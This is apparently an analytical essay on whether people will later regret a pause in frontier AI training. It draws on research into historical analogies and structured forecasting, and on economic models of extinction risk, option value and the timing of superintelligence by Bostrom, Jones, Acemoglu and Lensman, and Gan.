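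Experiments on analogy began with foreign policy, where officials have long argued by analogy with Munich or Vietnam. In Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), students of international conflict read about an imaginary crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. Gilovich varied details that were irrelevant to the decision. Some students read that refugees were fleeing in boxcars and that the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read that the refugees used small boats and that the room was named after Dean Rusk, the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students whose version recalled the Second World War recommended a more forceful response. Yet the two groups did not differ in how similar they thought the crisis was to either war, which suggests that the details influenced them without their noticing.

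Explicit comparisons also persuade, though only modestly. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's response to a foreign crisis. When the president justified the policy with a historical analogy, belief that it was the best available strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than when the president gave no analogy. Analogies persuaded more than an appeal to gut feeling but no more than other reasoned arguments, such as the advice of experts. A nuclear comparison might change opinion on AI by more or less than this, because voters don't know the history of reactors and the history of foreign crises equally well.

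The comparison people find natural also depends on what they have lived through. *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam* reports on surveys in five American states in 2004 and 2005 that asked whether the war in Iraq was more like Vietnam or the Second World War. People who had been alive during the Vietnam War were more likely to choose Vietnam.

The best-known evidence on how analogies influence officials is a case study, Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), rather than an experiment. Khong, a political scientist, used documents and interviews to examine the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He found that the Korean War was the analogy that most influenced President Johnson's advisers. They had learned from Korea that the United States could stop a communist invasion, but also that China would join the war if American troops went too far north.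 That would explain why they chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and an all-out attack. George Ball, a senior diplomat, compared the war with the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but he lost the argument.

Khong's account fits the details of the choice unusually well. But nobody can test what officials would have chosen in 1965 without the Korean War, and they may have picked the analogy to defend a decision they had already made. Blair and colleagues still describe the effect of analogies on policymakers as contested. They also cite the historian Ernest May, who found in 1973 that officials tend to seize on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits.

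### Forecasting with several comparisons

Analogies can improve forecasts when people use them methodically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts, ranging from a nurses' pay dispute to a hostile takeover. Experts who relied on their own judgment were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was, and noted which of the possible decisions each case's outcome matched. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and 46 per cent of these were right.

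Accuracy reached 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That figure may overstate how much the method helps, because experts were not randomly assigned to this group, and people who can recall two good analogies may simply be better forecasters.

The main comparison is also less secure than it looks. Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisons in Conflicts*, an earlier thesis on the same kind of test, gives the numbers of forecasts: 60 with structured analogies, of which 45 per cent were right, and 96 without, of which about a third were. The standard error of the difference is:

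√(0.45 × 0.55 / 60 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 96) ≈ 0.08

A gap of 12 percentage points is only one and a half times that, so luck could account for it. Structured analogies are the best-supported way of using analogies, but students in the same thesis who acted out the conflicts in role play did better, at 62 per cent. Experts' unaided forecasts were right less often when made with high confidence (28 per cent) than with low confidence (41 per cent), according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

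Green and Armstrong later tried the method on a question much closer to the one about AI. To forecast how the alarm over global warming would end, they collected 26 past expert-endorsed alarms that came with calls for costly action. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the approach and checked the two cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong had scored the warnings as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon protects people, and the government's response as harmful. But Gelman thought most observers would say that testing homes had saved lives at a reasonable cost.

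A reader of Gelman's blog noticed that none of the 26 warnings was scored as an accurate forecast, and another asked why vaccination was missing from the list. A fixed rule for combining cases does not prevent bias if one side chooses and scores them. Gelman also doubted that a bounded risk such as radon should be grouped with one that might threaten whole countries. That objection applies equally to many lists of past panics about technology.

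### Nuclear power as one case among six

Forecasters could apply the procedure to the question of whether most people, twenty years from now, will think a two-year limit on training frontier AI was a mistake. They would enter the likenesses, differences and present verdicts in the table before anyone made a forecast. The similarity ratings, out of 10, are invented for illustration.

| Past restriction | Main likeness | Main difference | Present verdict | Similarity |
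|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear slowdown | Fear of a rare disaster | Customers were disappearing | Regretted | 5 |
| German reactor closures | Fear of a rare disaster | Closed plants that already worked | Regretted | 3 |
| European block on GM crops | Little evidence at the start | Had no fixed end | Disputed | 4 |
| 1974 pause in DNA research | Short and specific | Little money at stake | Approved | 6 |
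| US ban on its germ weapons | Rivals might cheat | Nuclear weapons as a fallback | Approved | 4 |
| Limits on CFCs | Acted on a prediction | Substitutes were close | Approved | 3 |

One simple rule is to weight each verdict by its similarity:

share regretted = (5 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 3) = 32 per cent

A forecaster who considered only nuclear power would have answered 100 per cent. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary industrial product might raise the American nuclear case to 10 and cut the DNA pause to 3, which gives 48 per cent. Six famous cases are too poor a sample for these numbers to be real probabilities, but they show how much of the confident forecast came from looking at one technology.

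Listing the differences also reveals a weakness in the nuclear comparison. Most of the measured harm from closing reactors came from coal smoke, but people who kept using older AI models would not cause that kind of pollution.

The study of Nixon's trips suggests the further step of recording forecasts before any limit takes effect. Supporters and opponents could write down how long they expect the limit to last, what they expect it to cost, and which events would change their minds. Nobody could score a forecast about a disaster that the limit may have prevented, but the forecasts of cost and duration could be compared with what people later remember predicting.

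## Calculating which error costs more

Past cases can help forecast whether people will regret a limit on AI, but deciding whether the limit is worth having takes a separate calculation. That calculation depends on the chance of a catastrophe, the harm it would do, how far the limit would reduce that chance, and what would be lost by imposing it. Economists and philosophers have formally modeled this choice, and their answers range from stopping AI at once to accepting a very high risk of extinction.

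### One restriction at two levels of risk

Suppose unrestricted AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 100 units. A restriction that costs 2 units would halve that chance. Its net value is:

chance of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × harm − cost = 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 − 2 = 3

The restriction is worth 5 and costs 2, so it is justified. If the chance of catastrophe is only 1 per cent, it is worth 0.5 and is not justified. The break-even chance is 4 per cent.

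| Out of 100 cases | 10 per cent risk | 1 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe would have come anyway | 90 | 99 |
| The restriction prevents a catastrophe | 5 | 0.5 |
| A catastrophe comes despite the restriction | 5 | 0.5 |
| Net value of the restriction, in units | 3 | −1.5 |

The justified restriction looks like waste in 90 cases out of 100, and the unjustified one in 99. People looking back would therefore judge the two almost alike, although only the first was the right decision. Even the five cases where the justified restriction works look uneventful from the outside.

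An uneventful outcome hardly helps to tell the two risks apart. Suppose someone thinks at the start that the two levels of risk are equally likely, and then sees the restriction followed by no catastrophe. The probability that the risk was 10 per cent becomes:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.995) = 49 per cent

That is barely below the 50 per cent at the start.

### Waiting to learn more

Option value entered environmental economics through the question of whether to develop wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) describes an owner who does not yet know how much people will value the land in future. The owner can leave it alone now and still build next year, but cannot restore it after building.

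Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. The owner learns the true benefits at the start of the second. The option value of leaving the land alone in the first period is:

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Here P and D are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing the land, and E means the expected value. The first term is the owner's expected benefit from choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the highest expected benefit from choosing based only on averages. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore new information, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

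The same calculation applies to the AI example. Suppose officials think a 10 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk are equally likely. If they restrict AI now, they gain 3 units if the risk is 10 per cent and lose 1.5 if it is 1 per cent, for an average gain of 0.75. If they could find out which risk is real before deciding, they would restrict AI only in the dangerous case and gain 1.5 on average. Finding out is therefore worth 0.75 units, and a brief pause that settled the question would be worthwhile if it lost no more than that.

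Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A pause during which nobody studies the danger has none, though it may still delay the harm.

AI also differs from the land in a way that complicates the argument. Only one of the owner's choices is irreversible, but with AI both might be, since extinction is final and a ban could become permanent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes the general point in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, where it notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the loss of benefits. Suppose a permanent ban would forgo 50 units of benefit. The restriction's net value of 3 units then disappears if its chance of becoming permanent reaches:

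3 / 50 = 6 per cent

Several past moratoriums did become permanent, so this is a serious objection to a badly designed pause. But a later parliament could repeal a lasting ban, while extinction is irreversible. Winter and Bullock try to avoid both outcomes by having governments build up their legal powers and expertise before using them.

### Future generations and people alive now

How much a delay costs depends heavily on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, every year of delay forgoes an enormous number of possible lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of decades uses up only a tiny share of the available time. Extinction would lose all of it. Roughly, a delay is worthwhile when:

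reduction in the risk of extinction > length of the delay / length of the future

If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years. By this standard, if the catastrophe in the AI example is extinction, the restriction is worthwhile even when the risk is 1 per cent, provided it lasts decades rather than millions of years. This assumes that possible people count as much as living ones, and that humanity will last a billion years if it survives AI.

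Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches very different conclusions by counting only people who are alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now living will die without some great advance in medicine. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy compared with never launching it when:

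(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 per cent

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

A choice between now and never is also unrealistic, so Bostrom adds safety research that reduces the risk each year. In this version, the wait that maximises life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

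Here p is the initial risk and r the rate at which it falls. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the amount in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is immediately. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
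| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress on safety is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, there is soon little risk left to remove, and if it is very slow, people die during a wait that adds almost no safety.

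The AI example fits this model well. Suppose the initial risk is 10 per cent and safety research halves it every year. Waiting a year removes five percentage points of risk, while about 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes. So waiting is better, and the formula puts the best delay at about 19 months. If the initial risk is 1 per cent, a year's wait removes only half a percentage point of risk while the same 2.5 per cent die, so it is best to launch at once.

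Other assumptions can change the answer. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait in the basic model is zero. It becomes 29 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before, but returns to zero if life after a successful launch is also twice as good.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system they can study. The best policy is then usually to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei gave a similar reason for slowing down in 2026 and not in 2023.

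### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A commenter on the LessWrong version expected people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway, even though it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems.

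The model's largest omission is future generations, as Bostrom openly states. He claims only that counting just the living may be part of the correct view. Even if only living people count, the model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than a separate 10 per cent risk to each person, though many people would find the first much worse. Its averages also hide a conflict between the old and sick, who gain most from speed, and the young and healthy, who can wait.

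Bostrom accepts that ordinary medicine could change his results. If people became confident that treatments would soon slow ageing by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense. But he does not estimate how likely such treatments are, which matters a great deal because his results depend heavily on deaths from ageing.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire, and two of them depend on hindsight. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If campaigners call for a pause, fail to get it and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to them. Bostrom adds that a ban could last forever without anybody intending it. If the people in charge are always healthy and not yet old, each new group may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades.

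Other models concentrate on the survival of humanity. Since superintelligence might help people to avoid other disasters, McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if AI is dangerous compared with all the other risks combined, and to increase it if not. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, puts the best launch date at the point where:

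yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch = yearly risk of extinction from other causes

Suppose the other risk is 0.1 per cent a year, an invented figure. If AI's risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the best wait is about six years, compared with 19 months in Bostrom's model. The waits differ because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths against delay, while Binder's condition includes only extinction.

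### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked how much danger people should accept in order to become richer. In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year it runs, but also has a chance δ of ending humanity in that year. It is worth running for as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for an average American, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, an annual risk of 1 per cent is acceptable at first, because 1 × 6 is less than 10, but a risk of 2 per cent is not, because 2 × 6 is more than 10. Jones says both risk figures are made up.

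As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop using AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them. When γ is 1, people run AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

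Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. The highest acceptable risk is:

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with successful AI)

| γ | 10 per cent growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. If AI halved the death rate, people would be trading one risk of death for another, and their wealth would hardly matter. For the same reason, the 1,400 extra years of life dominate Bostrom's results.

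In the AI example, a 1 per cent risk is acceptable in every version in the table. For someone with a γ of 2, a 10 per cent risk is too high unless AI also makes people live longer. Without longer lives the limit is 4.9 per cent, so even a 5 per cent risk is slightly too high. Whether the gamble is acceptable therefore depends mainly on how much AI improves medicine, which is an assumption in Jones's model.

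In this model, caring more about the distant future can favour either more caution or less. If AI does not improve health, the acceptable risk falls as the future counts for more. But in one of Jones's examples, where AI lowers the death rate and the future is discounted very little, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent because every later generation would live longer too.

Jones's model leaves out safety research, and including it would make a delay more attractive. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds it to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses, and the corrected results favour a pause in some cases.

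### Why a faster technology may deserve slower adoption

The models of Bostrom and Jones treat AI as something people either launch or don't. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let it spread through the economy one sector at a time. The new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors could not then switch back. A sector should adopt it when:

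extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck with it after a disaster

Here, μ is the believed probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back to the old technology. The loss includes the continuing damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the believed probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and the disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

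A better technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do is large compared with its output, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power, while faster growth makes a few years of delay matter less in the long run. When the possible damage is comparatively small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

The case for waiting also depends on how people learn. For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, but they accept that early use might teach people more. Hanson's objection that people learn about AI mostly by using it therefore applies to a weak part of the model, though trials in a few low-risk sectors could supply some of the same knowledge.

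Governments might need to act because, in the model, companies bear only part of the damage they may cause and so adopt a risky technology too early. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman suggest is to ban it temporarily in the sectors where it could do the most harm. Their result concerns the use of AI and does not by itself support a limit on training.

### How much safety a delay would produce

The restriction in the AI example halves the risk only by assumption. If it removed only a tenth of a 10 per cent risk, it would bring a benefit of 1 unit and a loss of 2. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats uncertainty about how much a restriction reduces risk as the main problem.

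Gan studies a government that makes two promises about a leading AI company. The monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling of roughly 1 per cent, and no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. The scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The risk has to halve about 5.8 times:

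log₂(57) ≈ 5.8

If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take an estimated 2.9 months, and all of them together would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months. Both promises are therefore impossible to keep if safety research is less than about 57 per cent as productive as estimated (17.2 / 30).

The policy Gan constructs needs somewhat more than that minimum. The company works only on safety at first, then follows its original development path, starting late. By then it has more chips, so development needs a smaller share of them and the rest can stay on safety. At the lowest productivity that makes this policy work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

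That would be a very good deal, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and a government would have to make its promises before finding out.

### The year-2000 repairs

The absence of a disaster is hard to interpret even when engineers understand the danger well. For decades, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that fixing the code would cost the United States about $100 billion. When 2000 arrived with little disruption, many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger.

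Sceptics pointed out that Italy and South Korea had spent far less on repairs without suffering more harm. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries depended less on old programs and could use software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected. Some faults that programmers missed did cause harm. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

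Comparing countries cannot settle whether the repairs were worthwhile, because the countries that spent less had different computers. Both sides could be partly right, since correcting the code in banks and power companies may have prevented serious failures, while much of the later spending on minor systems achieved nothing. A precaution can have a large average benefit even if the last of the money spent on it is wasted.

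Engineers working on the year-2000 problem could copy an unrepaired program, set the clock forward and see what happened. AI regulators have no equivalent way to find out what a future system would do without a restriction. Researchers can test existing models in simulated situations, but they still have to guess how a more capable successor would behave in the real world.

### People who cannot give a verdict

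If the catastrophe in the AI example is extinction, hindsight becomes even less reliable. Imagine 100 societies that each leave AI unrestricted and face a 10 per cent risk. Ten die out, and the other 90 see that leaving AI unrestricted did no harm. Another 100 societies adopt the restriction. Five die out, five survive because of it, and 90 would have survived anyway. Each of the 95 survivors has lost 2 units to the restriction, and none can tell whether it saved them.

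A poll of the survivors would favour the societies that took the risk, even though the restriction was the better choice, because nobody from an extinct society is left to answer. The cases people remember can therefore include leaded petrol, since most of the people it harmed survived, but never a missed danger that caused extinction. Near misses may show that a risk of extinction existed, but only if somebody notices and records them.

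A ban can hide its victims too. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. Over a two-year pause, that comes to:

170,000 × 730 ≈ 124 million deaths

Most of those people would have died with or without the pause, since new treatments take years to test and reach patients. But some might have lived if AI had produced a cure sooner, and they could not answer any later poll about whether the pause was worth it. The families of the dead could not know whether an earlier cure would have reached their relatives in time.
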